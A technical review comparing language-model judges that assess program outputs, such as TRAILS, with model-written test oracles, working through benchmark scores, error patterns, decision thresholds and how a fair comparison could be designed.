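But a judge that can't see the code still sees the output, which may also influence it. For example, a shipping cost of 5 euros for a 50-euro order looks reasonable even if it's wrong. A model that writes the expected output from the docstring sees neither the code nor the output, so in this respect it is more independent than any judge.

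The main drawback of hiding the code is that the judge can only find bugs that show up in the outputs it receives. For example, `shipping_cost` returns the right amounts for orders of 20, 49 and 80 euros, so even a perfect judge would accept it. A reader who sees `total > 50` just below "50 euros or more" can spot the bug without running anything.

Real specifications also leave things out. The docstring doesn't say whether the total includes tax, and a judge that guesses wrong could raise a false alarm. The rest of the code might make this clear. One compromise is to show the judge the names, types and comments but not the function bodies, much as LLMProphet does, although comments can be out of date.

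Another approach is the division of work mentioned with S\*, in which the model that chooses the inputs is given the code and the judge isn't. Konstantinou and colleagues found that tests written without the code often trigger fewer faults, which is some evidence for this approach. For `shipping_cost`, the first model would choose exactly 50 as an input because the code compares the amount with 50, and the judge could then reject the result of 5 from the docstring alone.

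This doesn't work for bugs that a reader can spot in the code but can't easily trigger, such as one that appears only when two events happen at almost the same time. There is no wrong output to judge, so a developer has to decide from the code alone whether the bug is real.

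## How accurate are models that judge outputs, and what do they miss?

Tambon and Papadakis's evaluation of TRAILS seems to be the only sizeable test of judges that see a program's outputs but not its code. The judges did somewhat better than the same models reading the code, but they still made many mistakes, and some bugs never appeared in the outputs they judged.

### TRAILS's scores

The test used about 150 programs that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote for 119 LiveCodeBench problems from 2024, and about 300 human-written programs from CoCoClaNeL. About half the programs in each set are incorrect. Three mid-size open models, with reasoning switched off, ran each method three times. The table gives the average MCC, with TRAILS at a threshold of 0.8. "Code reader" means the same model reads the specification and the code, then thinks step by step before giving a verdict.

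| Collection | Model | TRAILS | Code reader | HoarePrompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3Coder | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| LiveCodeBench | Devstral-Small | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| LiveCodeBench | Olmo3.1-Instruct | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| CoCoClaNeL | Qwen3Coder | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| CoCoClaNeL | Devstral-Small | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| CoCoClaNeL | Olmo3.1-Instruct | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

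If half the programs are incorrect and both kinds of error are equally common, an MCC of 0.66 means that about 83% of the verdicts are right, 0.43 means about 72%, and 0.25 about 62%. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so two of the three judges were not much better than chance on CoCoClaNeL.

Tambon and Papadakis attribute the gap between the collections to LiveCodeBench's simpler tasks. The bugs in CoCoClaNeL are probably also subtler than the LiveCodeBench bugs, which came from a small 2024 model.

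TRAILS beats the code reader in all six rows, by about 0.05 to 0.14 in MCC. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but with 150 to 300 programs, an MCC has a sampling error of roughly 0.05 to 0.07, which is as large as four of the six leads. The six rows also share two sets of programs, so the results aren't independent. The paper's headline improvement of up to 39% is the rise from 0.186 to 0.259 for Qwen3Coder on CoCoClaNeL. The percentage is large because the starting score is low, and it comes from a threshold of 0.7, not the 0.8 the researchers chose.

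Choosing the threshold on the same programs that supply the results is a weakness, but it doesn't seem to matter much here. Choosing it from LiveCodeBench alone would have given 0.7, which has a slightly higher average there, and TRAILS still beats the code reader on CoCoClaNeL with all three models at that threshold. CoCoClaNeL alone would have given 0.8, at which TRAILS also beats the code reader on LiveCodeBench with all three models. At 0.6, the average lead falls by about half, and TRAILS with Olmo3.1-Instruct does slightly worse than the code reader on CoCoClaNeL.

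The difference in token use is harder to dismiss. TRAILS used 12 to 22 times as many tokens as the code reader, and 1.1 to 2.5 times as many as HoarePrompt. With the same number of tokens, the code reader could have examined each program a dozen times and taken a vote, or reasoned at much greater length. Tambon and Papadakis didn't test either option.

### Fewer false alarms, more missed bugs

Voting helps only if a model's mistakes vary from run to run. The paper also counts the programs that each method labelled correctly in all three runs:

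| Collection and model | Correct programs accepted, TRAILS | Correct programs accepted, code reader | Incorrect programs rejected, TRAILS | Incorrect programs rejected, code reader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3Coder | 57 | 49 | 53 | 59 |
| LiveCodeBench, Devstral-Small | 44 | 57 | 47 | 29 |
| LiveCodeBench, Olmo3.1-Instruct | 49 | 38 | 54 | 54 |
| CoCoClaNeL, Qwen3Coder | 81 | 33 | 59 | 115 |
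| CoCoClaNeL, Devstral-Small | 67 | 48 | 68 | 87 |
| CoCoClaNeL, Olmo3.1-Instruct | 100 | 37 | 77 | 129 |

On CoCoClaNeL, the code reader reliably caught far more of the incorrect programs, and TRAILS reliably accepted far more of the correct ones. Overall they were about even, with TRAILS right every time on 140, 135 and 177 programs for the three models, and the code reader on 148, 135 and 166. On LiveCodeBench, TRAILS had a small lead with each model (304 programs against 286 in total).

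Tambon and Papadakis nevertheless conclude that TRAILS is more stable, because they divide these counts by the number of "reachable" programs, those that received the relevant label in at least one run. On CoCoClaNeL, this gives TRAILS 74% to 80% for incorrect programs and the code reader 56% to 62%. But the percentages don't fit the definition. A program with mixed verdicts received both labels, so it should count under both. Yet for every method and model, the denominators implied by the percentages for the two labels add up to 149 for LiveCodeBench and 308 for CoCoClaNeL. Those totals are evidently the sizes of the collections, so each program counts only once.

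The numbers make sense if the score for "incorrect" is the share of programs rejected in all three runs that were in fact incorrect. On this reading, Qwen3Coder as a code reader rejected 206 of the 308 CoCoClaNeL programs every time, and 115 of these (56%) were incorrect. About half of the collection is incorrect, so a program rejected every time is only slightly more likely than average to be incorrect. TRAILS with the same model rejected 79 programs every time, and 59 of these (75%) were incorrect. Its rejections are therefore more reliable, but it misses more bugs.

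This would also mean that Qwen3Coder as a code reader rejected about 90 correct programs in every run. Asking it again and taking a vote would not have reversed these rejections, so a larger budget for repeated runs would probably not have closed the gap. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a study of multiple-choice science questions and other benchmarks, likewise finds that a model's agreement with itself predicts correctness only weakly, with no correlation above 0.6.

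The code reader may lean towards "incorrect" partly because humans wrote the code in CoCoClaNeL. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) reports that all the judge models it tested underrated the correctness of human-written code. In 19% of the wrong rejections, the model had misunderstood a statement in the code.

One correct LiveCodeBench program computes how many letters of a word must change so that no two neighbouring letters are the same or adjacent in the alphabet. For "abc" it returns 1. The model that read the code traced this example, overlooked a condition that ends the loop early, and got 2. An output judge under TRAILS can't make that mistake, because a computer runs the loop and the judge only has to assess the result.

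The two methods fail on different programs, so combining them might improve accuracy. With Qwen3Coder on CoCoClaNeL, the code reader always caught 71 incorrect programs that TRAILS didn't always catch, and TRAILS always accepted 63 correct programs that the code reader didn't always accept. But a combination needs a way to decide which method to trust when they disagree, which Tambon and Papadakis leave to future work.

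### Bugs that the judge never sees

To find out where TRAILS goes wrong, the researchers read programs that at least two of the models had consistently mislabelled. They describe two problems, neither caused by the judge.

TRAILS misses some bugs because it discards inputs on which the program crashes. For example, a LiveCodeBench program calculates how many steps it takes to turn a number *x* into a number *y*. It works when *x* is at most *y*, but when *x* is larger, the function calls itself endlessly and crashes. TRAILS had identified "*x* larger than *y*" as a scenario, but every input for it crashed, so the judge saw outputs only from the other two scenarios. It correctly marked those outputs as correct, and the program passed.

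This seems fixable. A model could check whether the crashing input meets the conditions in the specification, and if it does, the crash is evidence of a bug. The check would sometimes be wrong, but TRAILS currently discards this evidence.

The other problem is that the scenarios can leave out the inputs that expose a bug. One program, which had to count the substrings of a word that meet certain conditions on vowels and consonants, mishandled substrings that don't begin at the first letter. Most runs produced scenarios about the length of the word or the size of another parameter, but none about where a substring begins. When a run included an input that exposed the bug, the models generally noticed the wrong output.

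Tambon and Papadakis don't say how many errors each problem caused, and both examples are missed bugs. Bad inputs can also produce false alarms, because TRAILS rejects a program when it repeatedly fails to find a working input. An input can also break the rules of the problem without crashing the program. The output may then be meaningless, and the judge may reject it. The paper doesn't report the judge's accuracy on single outputs, so readers can't tell from it how much of the low score on CoCoClaNeL is due to judging.

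Other studies suggest that finding the right input is often a serious obstacle. In *VIBEPASS* (2026), frontier models were told that a program was faulty and had to write a test that exposes the fault. On average, 86% of their inputs were valid, but only 61% of the tests succeeded. A test seems to count only if its expected output is also right, so the inputs explain only part of the difference. The models succeeded 71% of the time on programs they had judged correctly in a separate trial and 34% of the time on the others, so spotting a bug and finding an input that exposes it are evidently related skills.

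The share of faults a model exposes also depends on the kind of fault. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), Qwen3-32B exposed 52% of the faults that lead to a wrong answer, 39% of those that lead to a crash and 21% of those that make a program too slow. A better output judge would not help with a program that is only too slow, because its output is not wrong.

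### How judges respond to single outputs

*Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring the judge by itself. For 200 problems from the Japanese contest site AtCoder, models received the problem statement and a test case (an input with an output) and judged whether the case was right.

One set contained the site's official cases, all of them correct. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from early 2025, accepted up to 90% of them and did about as well on hard problems as on easy ones. A judge that accepted everything would score 100%, so this figure measures only how often the model rejects correct cases. The other set contained cases that a model had written itself, some correct and some incorrect. When the model judged these, it mostly erred by accepting incorrect ones.

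This fits the idea that a model that misunderstands a problem will make the same mistake when writing a program and when judging its output. TRAILS differs slightly from that situation because the wrong outputs were the model's own predictions, not the results of running a faulty program. A programmer's bug may produce an output that the judge would never have predicted, which should be easier to reject.

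The evidence for other weaknesses comes mainly from mathematics and general knowledge. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions to about 4,400 problems without showing them the right answers. The judges tended to solve each problem themselves and then compare the solution with their own. They rejected more correct solutions as the problems got harder. On hard problems, the judge's own answer contained a mistake in 39% of these wrong rejections.

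We would expect this error pattern from a judge that works by predicting the output. It counts against the claim that judging is easier, because on such problems judging includes predicting. The difficulty of the problem had no consistent effect on how many wrong solutions the judges caught.

How often the judges caught wrong solutions did depend on which model had written them. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The pattern held for nearly all the judges. Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that weak models contradict themselves, while strong ones make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

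It is unclear how far this carries over to program outputs. The judges in that study read whole written solutions, which can persuade a reader, while an output such as 251,502 comes without an argument. But better programmers, whether people or models, tend to leave only subtle bugs, so a judge that does well on a weak model's programs may do much worse on a strong model's.

### Judges from the same family

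In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model's ability to catch a mistake depends on which model made it. They tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, including sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics. Models that were better at solving the problems were better judges overall. But they were also more likely than weaker solvers to accept their own wrong answers and those of other models in the same family. They were slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

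This result could arise because the judge misses the same mistakes as the model that wrote the solution, or because that model had already checked its work. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers but only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model corrects every mistake it can detect before it answers, it will find few more when it judges that answer.

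Self-judging may also cause errors with software. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), gpt5.3-codex translated contest problems into formal specifications and then judged its own translations. It wrongly rejected 26 of 336 good translations (8%) and accepted 49 of 191 bad ones (26%). No other model judged the same translations, so we don't know how many of these errors came from self-judging.

The obvious precaution is to use a judge from a different family than the model that wrote the program. TRAILS took this precaution only partly. It didn't use the same model in both roles, but Qwen2.5-Coder wrote the LiveCodeBench programs and Qwen3Coder was one of the judges. This can't have done much harm, since Qwen3Coder had the best score on that collection. The problem doesn't arise on CoCoClaNeL, because people wrote the programs.

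Even a different family gives only partial protection. Zhang and colleagues compared which tests each faulty program failed, and found that programs by different models failed in much more similar ways than programs by different people. (Their measure also counts the tests that both programs pass, so it makes all programs look fairly similar, but the contrast with people remains.)

### The value shown, and long outputs

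A judge has to see the program's answer, which may bias its own calculation towards that answer. *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) has models check a proposed answer to a mathematical problem before they solve it. The models solved clearly more problems when the proposed answer was correct, even though they didn't know it was. The paper takes this as evidence that verifying is easier than generating, but it could also mean that models tend to adopt the answer they are shown. When the proposed answer was arbitrary, such as "1" or "2025", its exact value mattered less than whether checking it led the model to a useful constraint.

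A faulty program usually returns a slightly wrong output, and rarely something as arbitrary as "2025". It would be useful to test a judge on the same input several times, with the right output, a slightly wrong one and an absurd one. Apart from Ruberto and colleagues' 20 queries about flight dates, nobody seems to have done this for programs.

Long and structured outputs are another gap in the evidence. Zhang and colleagues left out every test case of more than 200 characters, and contest programs often return a single number or word. A program that produces an invoice or a timetable may return several pages with only one wrong entry.

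Studies of related tasks found that longer inputs sometimes lower models' performance. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) had models look up information in structured data. As the data grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, GPT-4o's performance fell by 7% and Mistral-large's by 91%. Both models are old, and looking something up is only part of judging. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested newer judges, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6, on long texts. Accuracy generally fell with length on only three of its six collections, so length alone doesn't determine how hard a text is to judge.

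### When the specification is unclear

Tambon and Papadakis removed two CoCoClaNeL problems because their descriptions were incomplete, so their scores say little about vague specifications.

When a model rejects a program that is labelled correct, the requirement is sometimes ambiguous, but the label may also be wrong. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had six current models review short Python and Java programs from well-known collections, then examined all 135 programs labelled correct that at least one model had rejected when asked to explain and fix any fault. The requirement was ambiguous in 29 cases. In 77 cases, the program was defective and the benchmark was wrong to call it correct. For example, some of the Java programs failed on very large numbers.

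False-alarm rates in this field depend on how accurately the programs are labelled. The six models rejected 10.6% of correct programs under the benchmark's labels, after a first round of corrections, but only 3.7% under labels checked against the written requirements. Some of TRAILS's false alarms may also be real bugs that the hidden tests don't cover, though nobody has checked.

Vague specifications also cause errors in written oracles. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes a system in which one group of agents builds software and another tests it against the specification. Between 0.7% and 2.3% of the tests checked for something the specification didn't require. Most of these concerned behaviour that the specification leaves open, such as whether to accept passwords containing characters that the program can't encode. A fault in the test-running software caused more trouble, silently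 failing every test of one type until one of the building agents refused to accept the results.

### Frontier models

Tambon and Papadakis chose models with modest scores on LiveCodeBench so that the results would reflect the method more than the model. No one seems to have published results for TRAILS with a frontier model, or even with reasoning turned on.

The closest result for a recent frontier model comes from materials science. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) wrote 755 questions that a computer can answer from a database of 45,441 experimental solar cells, such as what the median efficiency is for a certain type of cell. One of their systems, which used Qwen3-14B to write database queries and report the results, was right 52.6% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 then judged the answers under three conditions.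 The MCC in the table and the first figure for correct answers accepted are calculated from the rates in the paper.

| What the judge saw | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | MCC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question and answer | 46.6% | about 84% | about 0.40 |
| The same, with retrieved text, the queries and their results | 26.0% | 75.8% | about 0.50 |

In the third condition, Opus 5.5 also saw the right answer, and it accepted only 0.8% of the wrong ones. *Compile by Training* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-5.5, which agreed with human labels on 97.7% of 128 outputs when it had the specification, the input and a reference output. These models therefore make few errors when comparing two outputs, but without a reference they lack a way to determine what the output should be.

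The figures for Opus 5.5 are not a fair estimate of how it would do in TRAILS, because it judged outputs without seeing the database, which was part of the input. This is like judging a program that reads far more data than fits into a prompt. A contest problem, by contrast, usually comes with a short, complete input, and a frontier model could often work out the answer.

But the study does show that plausibility is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. Without the right answer, Opus 5.5 did no better than chance on comparisons between materials and on trends over time. On questions about a single paper, it accepted 35% of the wrong answers. Papers on solar cells report many devices, and the wrong answer was often a real number for a different device. The judge also had no information on whether a question about the highest efficiency was meant to include cells tested under indoor light.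 It accepted 47% of the wrong answers from the database system but only 6% to 11% of those from weaker systems that searched texts, which matches the finding that better systems' mistakes are harder to catch.

Showing Opus 5.5 the queries and their results cut its missed errors by nearly half. It noticed, for instance, that a query had calculated a mean when the question required a median. But its false alarms rose from about 16% to 24%. The drop in missed errors complicates the case for hiding code from a judge, though Han and colleagues can't say whether the queries or the results helped.

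Reading code is also a much stronger alternative now than it was in TRAILS's evaluation. The six models in Farrag's study, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs when asked only for a verdict. With their false-alarm rate of 10.6%, this gives an MCC of about 0.90. However, the programs are short and have been public for years, so the models may remember some of them, and the bugs in CoCoClaNeL are surely harder to detect.

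Farrag also tested whether real outputs help a model that reads the code. In one condition, the models saw the code, the results of running the requirement's examples, and the expected values. False alarms fell by 1.5 percentage points and missed bugs by 0.5. With the checked labels, the effect on false alarms was too small to distinguish from zero. These examples are weak evidence because many buggy programs pass them. A judge in TRAILS instead gets new inputs chosen to cover different scenarios. Nobody seems to have had a current reasoning model judge the same programs twice, once from the code and once from only the outputs on such inputs.

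## Has judging been shown to beat writing oracles in a direct comparison?

Judging has not been shown to beat writing oracles in a direct comparison. Tambon and Papadakis chose judging partly because earlier studies had found that models struggle to write oracles, but they never had their own models state the expected outputs for TRAILS's inputs. The addition would have been small, at most about 4,000 extra model calls per run, because TRAILS had at most nine inputs for each of about 450 programs.

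The earlier studies don't fill this gap. The TRAILS paper cites three of them: the study in which Tester rejected nearly every correct program; a 2024 study by Huang, Zhang and colleagues of tests written from faulty code; and a 2024 evaluation of model-written unit tests. All three used older models, and the faulty code itself caused much of the trouble in the Huang and Zhang study.

No other experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have run both methods on the same inputs, though a few come close.

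### The closest experiments

In the S\* experiment, a model that compared outputs picked correct programs slightly more often than model-written tests did. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o mini for both jobs, but the two methods used different inputs and different numbers of model calls. With eight candidates, the judge could have up to 28 pairs of programs to compare, while the test writer got one prompt asking for a complete set of inputs and outputs.

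Li and colleagues didn't compare S\* with LLMCodeChoice, a 2024 system that Tambon and Papadakis mention as related work. Like S\*, LLMCodeChoice looks for inputs on which candidate programs disagree, but it then has a model predict the right output. Running both systems on the same inputs would come close to settling whether judging beats writing oracles for this kind of task.

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models as judges of programs, repairs and test cases. To create the test cases, three models read a programming problem and an input and wrote the expected output. A judge then saw the problem and two of these input-output pairs, one right and one wrong, and had to pick the right one without seeing any code.

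Random guessing would score 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which doesn't reason before answering, scored 53%, and several other models without reasoning were no better. The reasoning models ranged from 54% (Qwen3-8B) to 79% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Most judges were less accurate on test cases than on programs or repairs, which Jiang and colleagues attribute partly to the lack of code and error messages.

These scores don't show that judging is easier than writing, because the prompt instructed most of the judges to write their own answer first and compare. Suppose a judge does this, picks the case that matches its answer, and guesses if neither does. If it works out a share *p* of the outputs correctly, and its mistakes never match the wrong case, it picks the right case with probability

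$$p+\frac{1-p}{2}=\frac{1+p}{2}$$

A score of 79% then requires *p* to be about 0.59. Gemini 2.5 Pro's result is therefore what we would expect from a model that writes the right output 59% of the time and has no special talent for judging. The paper compares the judges with one another but doesn't compare their scores with their own accuracy at writing outputs. Accuracy figures from the full LiveCodeBench collection can't be used for that comparison, because Jiang and colleagues dropped problems for which they had only right or only wrong outputs.

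In *Coding Triangle*, Zhang and colleagues remark that most of the input-output pairs a model writes directly are incorrect, so they used official solutions to compute the outputs. One of their judges accepted 90% of official test cases. This doesn't show that judging is more reliable, because those cases were all correct and the 90% therefore doesn't measure how often the judge misses bugs.

Pooling results from separate studies won't settle the question either. Mughal and Bilal decided against combining effectiveness figures in their review because the studies differ too much in benchmark and metric, and 53 of the 83 use their own benchmark. The two methods also tend to base their verdicts on different sources. The verdict rests mainly on the program's code or existing tests in none of the 16 studies where the model is the judge, but in 17 of the other 67. Comparing the two groups' averages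 would partly measure that difference.

### A study in which writing did better

*Do LLMs generate test oracles that capture the actual or the expected program behaviour?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on both tasks and found it better at writing assertions than at judging them. The tests came from 24 open-source Java projects, and the test generator EvoSuite had written the steps before the assertion. In the writing task, the model added five assertions to those steps. In the judging task, it received one finished assertion and classified it as correct or incorrect.

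Each prompt had three versions. The shortest contained the method under test and the steps of the test, another added the documentation comment, and the longest added the whole class. Between 57% and 60% of the assertions the model wrote passed when run, depending on the version.

For the judging task, Konstantinou and colleagues combined correct and buggy code with correct and wrong assertions. The `shipping_cost` function shows why all four combinations are useful. When the code contains the buggy line `total > 50`, the assertion `shipping_cost(50) == 0` is correct but fails when run. A judge that checks it against the intended behaviour accepts it, while one that checks it against the code rejects it. The ranges in the table cover the three prompts.

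| Code | Assertion | Right verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Correct | 41–46% |
| Buggy | Correct | 32–37% |
| Correct | Wrong | 51–62% |
| Buggy | Wrong | 80–84% |

Correct assertions did 8 to 9 percentage points worse next to buggy code, which suggests that the code influenced the verdicts. The jump from 51–62% to 80–84% for wrong assertions is harder to understand, because a wrong assertion contradicts the correct code too and should be about as easy to reject in either case. Konstantinou and colleagues don't explain the jump.

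When these figures are converted to acceptance rates, the judge given correct code and the shortest prompt accepted 41% of the correct assertions and 44% of the wrong ones. With the longest prompt, it accepted 45% and 38%. Assuming equal numbers of correct and wrong assertions, the MCC was between about −0.04 and 0.07, so the verdicts were little different from guessing. With buggy code, the MCC was about 0.18 to 0.24.

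The paper's headline result is that writing assertions was up to 18 percentage points more accurate than judging them. This appears to be the difference between 59% of written assertions passing and 41% of correct assertions being recognised, both with the shortest prompt. It leaves out the wrong assertions, on which the judge did better. Averaging over correct and wrong assertions, still with correct code, reduces the lead to between 6 and 11 points. But random guessing would also score 50% on that average, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the judge is good.

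Konstantinou and colleagues also point out that for 89% to 94% of the tests, at least one of the five written assertions passed, and they contrast this with judging accuracy of around 50%. This comparison allows five attempts at writing an assertion but only one at judging.

### What made the two tasks unequal

The most serious problem is that the writer saw only correct code. It could work out what the method returned and write an assertion that passed. The judge was given buggy code in half of its cases. Only the table's rows for correct code can therefore be compared with the 57–60%.

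The writer could also choose what to assert, while the judge had to rule on whatever assertion it received. If the exact return value was hard to work out, the writer could make a safer claim, such as that the result wasn't empty. This freedom probably raised its pass rate, but the model wasn't just writing trivial checks. In a separate experiment with planted faults, tests with the model's assertions caught 18% to 20% of the faults, slightly more than the 17% to 18% caught with EvoSuite's.

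The judging prompt also left no room for written reasoning, because it asked whether the assertion was correct and ended "Answer with only one word." The writing prompt had the same limitation, since it allowed only the five assertions. TRAILS lets its judge reason step by step before the verdict, and reasoning made a large difference in CodeJudgeBench.

The word "correct" was ambiguous. When Konstantinou and colleagues asked the model to justify some of its wrong rejections, it often replied that the assertion was true but too vague. In one example, it acknowledged that the method returned the asserted value and the assertion would pass, but still called the assertion incorrect because the test didn't verify enough. Explanations given afterwards may not reflect the real cause of a verdict, but these suggest that the model was partly grading the quality of the test. A judge that receives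 an output and a specification has less reason to misread the question this way.

The correct and wrong assertions also came from different sources. EvoSuite wrote the correct ones, and the wrong ones were the model's own failed attempts from the writing task. So the judge had to catch mistakes that the same model had made, and it may have reacted to differences in style unrelated to correctness.

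EvoSuite's unhelpful names may also have hurt the results. In a separate experiment with tests written by developers, the model recognised 43% to 53% of correct assertions. Replacing the test and variable names with EvoSuite-like ones lowered this to between 28% and 43%. In the main experiment, both judging and writing were exposed to such names, because the model also continued EvoSuite's tests when it wrote assertions.

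The study is good evidence that GPT-3.5 Turbo was a bad judge under this prompt, but with so many differences between the two tasks, it is weak evidence that writing oracles is easier in general. The model is also years out of date. Later work has mostly cited the study for other findings. The TRAILS paper, which Papadakis also co-authored, cites it for the finding that models follow the code. Charoosaei and colleagues, whose team also includes Papadakis, cite it for that finding and for the comparison with EvoSuite. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of writing and judging with a current model.

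### How the decision rule distorts comparisons

TRAILS scored much higher than Tester on programs from CoCoClaNeL, but this isn't a direct comparison of judging with writing oracles, because the two used different models and different rules for turning results on single outputs into verdicts on programs. Tester rejects a program that fails any test, while TRAILS accepts a program if the judge approves at least 80% of its outputs.

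Suppose a model states the right expected output 90% of the time and writes 17 tests, about as many as Tester averaged with two of its models. If a program must pass every test, a correct one will pass only 17% of the time (0.9¹⁷). Suppose also that a judge accepts 90% of correct outputs and sees nine of them. TRAILS's 80% threshold allows one rejection, so the judge accepts a correct program 77% of the time. The judge looks more than four times as good, even though both methods wrongly reject 10% of correct outputs.

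Applying the 80% threshold to the written tests reverses the ranking. A program can then fail three of the 17 tests and still be accepted, and the test writer accepts 92% of correct programs.

The leniency has a price. If the same judge catches 80% of wrong outputs and a bug shows on only one of the nine pairs, the buggy program can get through in three ways. The judge may accept everything, reject only the wrong output, or miss the wrong output and reject one of the eight correct ones. The chances add up to

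$$0.2\times0.9^8+0.8\times0.9^8+0.2\times8\times0.1\times0.9^7\approx0.09+0.34+0.08=0.51$$

If all pairs must pass, only the 0.09 remains. The table also covers a bug that shows on three pairs, and gives the MCC for a collection where half the programs are buggy.

| | All must pass | At least 80% must pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct programs accepted | 39% | 77% |
| Buggy programs accepted, bug shows on one pair | 9% | 51% |
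| Buggy programs accepted, bug shows on three pairs | 0.4% | 6% |
| MCC, bug shows on one pair | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| MCC, bug shows on three pairs | 0.48 | 0.73 |

The lenient rule does much better than the strict one when bugs show up often, and slightly worse when they are hard to trigger. The same judge could therefore look mediocre or good depending on which rule, inputs or bugs an experiment uses.

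Wrong expected outputs do even less harm when they are used to choose the program that passes the most tests, as in the test-writing method in the S\* experiment. All the candidates will usually fail a test whose expected output is wrong, so their ranking stays the same. This may partly explain why model-written tests came so close to S\* but did so badly in Tester.

All these figures assume that errors on different inputs are independent, which they aren't. For example, a judge might misread the specification of one problem in ten, reject every correct output for that problem, and accept every correct output for the others. It would still reject 10% of correct outputs overall, but it would accept 90% of correct programs under either rule.

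Tester's errors were far from independent. If half of its expected outputs were wrong and the errors were independent, a correct program would pass all 17 tests about once in 131,000 attempts. Tester accepted about one correct program in 15. Its errors must have been concentrated in certain problems, so a lenient threshold would have helped it less than the 92% suggests.

### What a fair experiment would look like

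A fair experiment would run programs already known to be correct or incorrect on a fixed set of inputs, and test one model on two jobs. When writing oracles, the model would read the specification and an input and write the expected output, which a computer would compare with the program's output. When judging, it would read the specification, the input and the program's output, and decide whether that output is correct. The model would reason before answering in both jobs or in neither, and would never see the programs' code.

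A direct comparison would have to use the same inputs for judging and for writing oracles, chosen before either begins. TRAILS repairs or discards inputs that crash the program, while some of Tester's tests probably had the wrong input format. Such differences could easily affect the results more than the choice between judging and writing oracles.

They would also need to know which individual outputs are correct, since a buggy program returns correct outputs on many inputs. Liang and colleagues' panel of accepted programs is a good example of how to check this. They consult the panel only after the model has finished, so the check can't influence which tests the model writes. They call the result agreement rather than truth because accepted programs can share a defect.

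Such a check can't rely on exact comparison when a problem has several valid answers, which is common. For 25.4% of its problems, the test-generation pipeline in *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) needed a special function to decide whether two outputs were equivalent. A language model wrote those functions, so an experiment would do better to use the contest organisers' checkers where they exist.

The result of a comparison at equal token budgets may depend on how many programs are tested per problem. An expected output, once written, can be reused for every program that solves the same problem, but a judge needs a new call for each program. With nine inputs and ten programs, the judge makes 90 calls and the writer makes nine. Given the same 90 calls, the writer could make ten attempts per input and keep the most common answer. With only one program, which is the case TRAILS is designed for, the writer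 loses this advantage because both make nine calls. It would make sense to report both cases.

The comparison should also include a strong method for writing oracles. Han and colleagues report that DuET, which has a model write code and pseudocode before it predicts an output, gains 13.6 percentage points on LiveCodeBench. DuET belongs in a separate condition because it does part of the work by running the generated code.

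A comparison should first report false alarms and missed bugs on single outputs, where no decision rule can affect the results. For verdicts on whole programs, both methods should use the same rule, and the researchers should choose its threshold on problems they exclude from the results. Reporting results at several thresholds would be better than reporting them at one.

An experiment could also have the judge commit to its own answer before it sees the program's. If this doesn't change its accuracy, the judge is probably predicting and comparing anyway. If the judge is more accurate when it sees the output from the start, the output must be giving it useful information, and if it is less accurate, the output is misleading it.

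Finally, the results need to be separated by kind of output, because the arguments for judging are strongest when outputs are easy to check or have several valid answers, and weakest when the output is a single count or a yes-or-no answer.

Splitting the results by kind of output requires a large experiment. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 85% accuracy requires about 900 independent outputs per method, or fewer if both methods are tested on the same outputs and tend to fail on the same ones. Outputs from the same problem are not independent, so nine of them provide much less information than nine from different problems. TRAILS's two collections together contain 280 problems, which is probably too few to detect a small difference within each kind of output.

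If judging beat written oracles only on tasks with several valid outputs, it would be because the oracles relied on exact matching. A model might then do just as well by writing a short program that checks whether an output is valid.

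## What changes when the model writes checking code instead of stating the expected output?

A model that writes a program to work out the expected output doesn't have to do the arithmetic itself. If the program under test must count the pairs in a list that add up to a target, for example, the model can write

```python
from itertools import combinations

def count_pairs(numbers, target):
    return sum(a + b == target for a, b in combinations(numbers, 2))
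```

and leave the counting to the computer.

Miscalculation caused 58% of the false alarms in the audit of Tester, and it is a large part of why stating an output might be harder than judging one. Writing code removes this problem, so this argument for judging applies only to models that work without tools. A judge with tools can also write `count_pairs`, run it and compare the result with the program's output, but it has then written a test oracle and used it only once.

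The model can still misread the specification or write ordinary bugs into the checking code. Han and colleagues compared having the model state the expected output with using TestChain, a 2024 method in which the model writes a program for the problem and a computer runs it. The table gives the share of correct outputs on 76 LiveCodeBench problems when the most common of ten answers is used. DuET adds ten more answers, which the model produces by writing pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) and working through it step by step.

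| Model | States the output | Runs its own program | DuET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.0% | 46.3% | 53.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.5% | 71.5% | 78.3% |
| Mistral Large | 59.2% | 55.7% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.4% | 74.3% | 81.6% |

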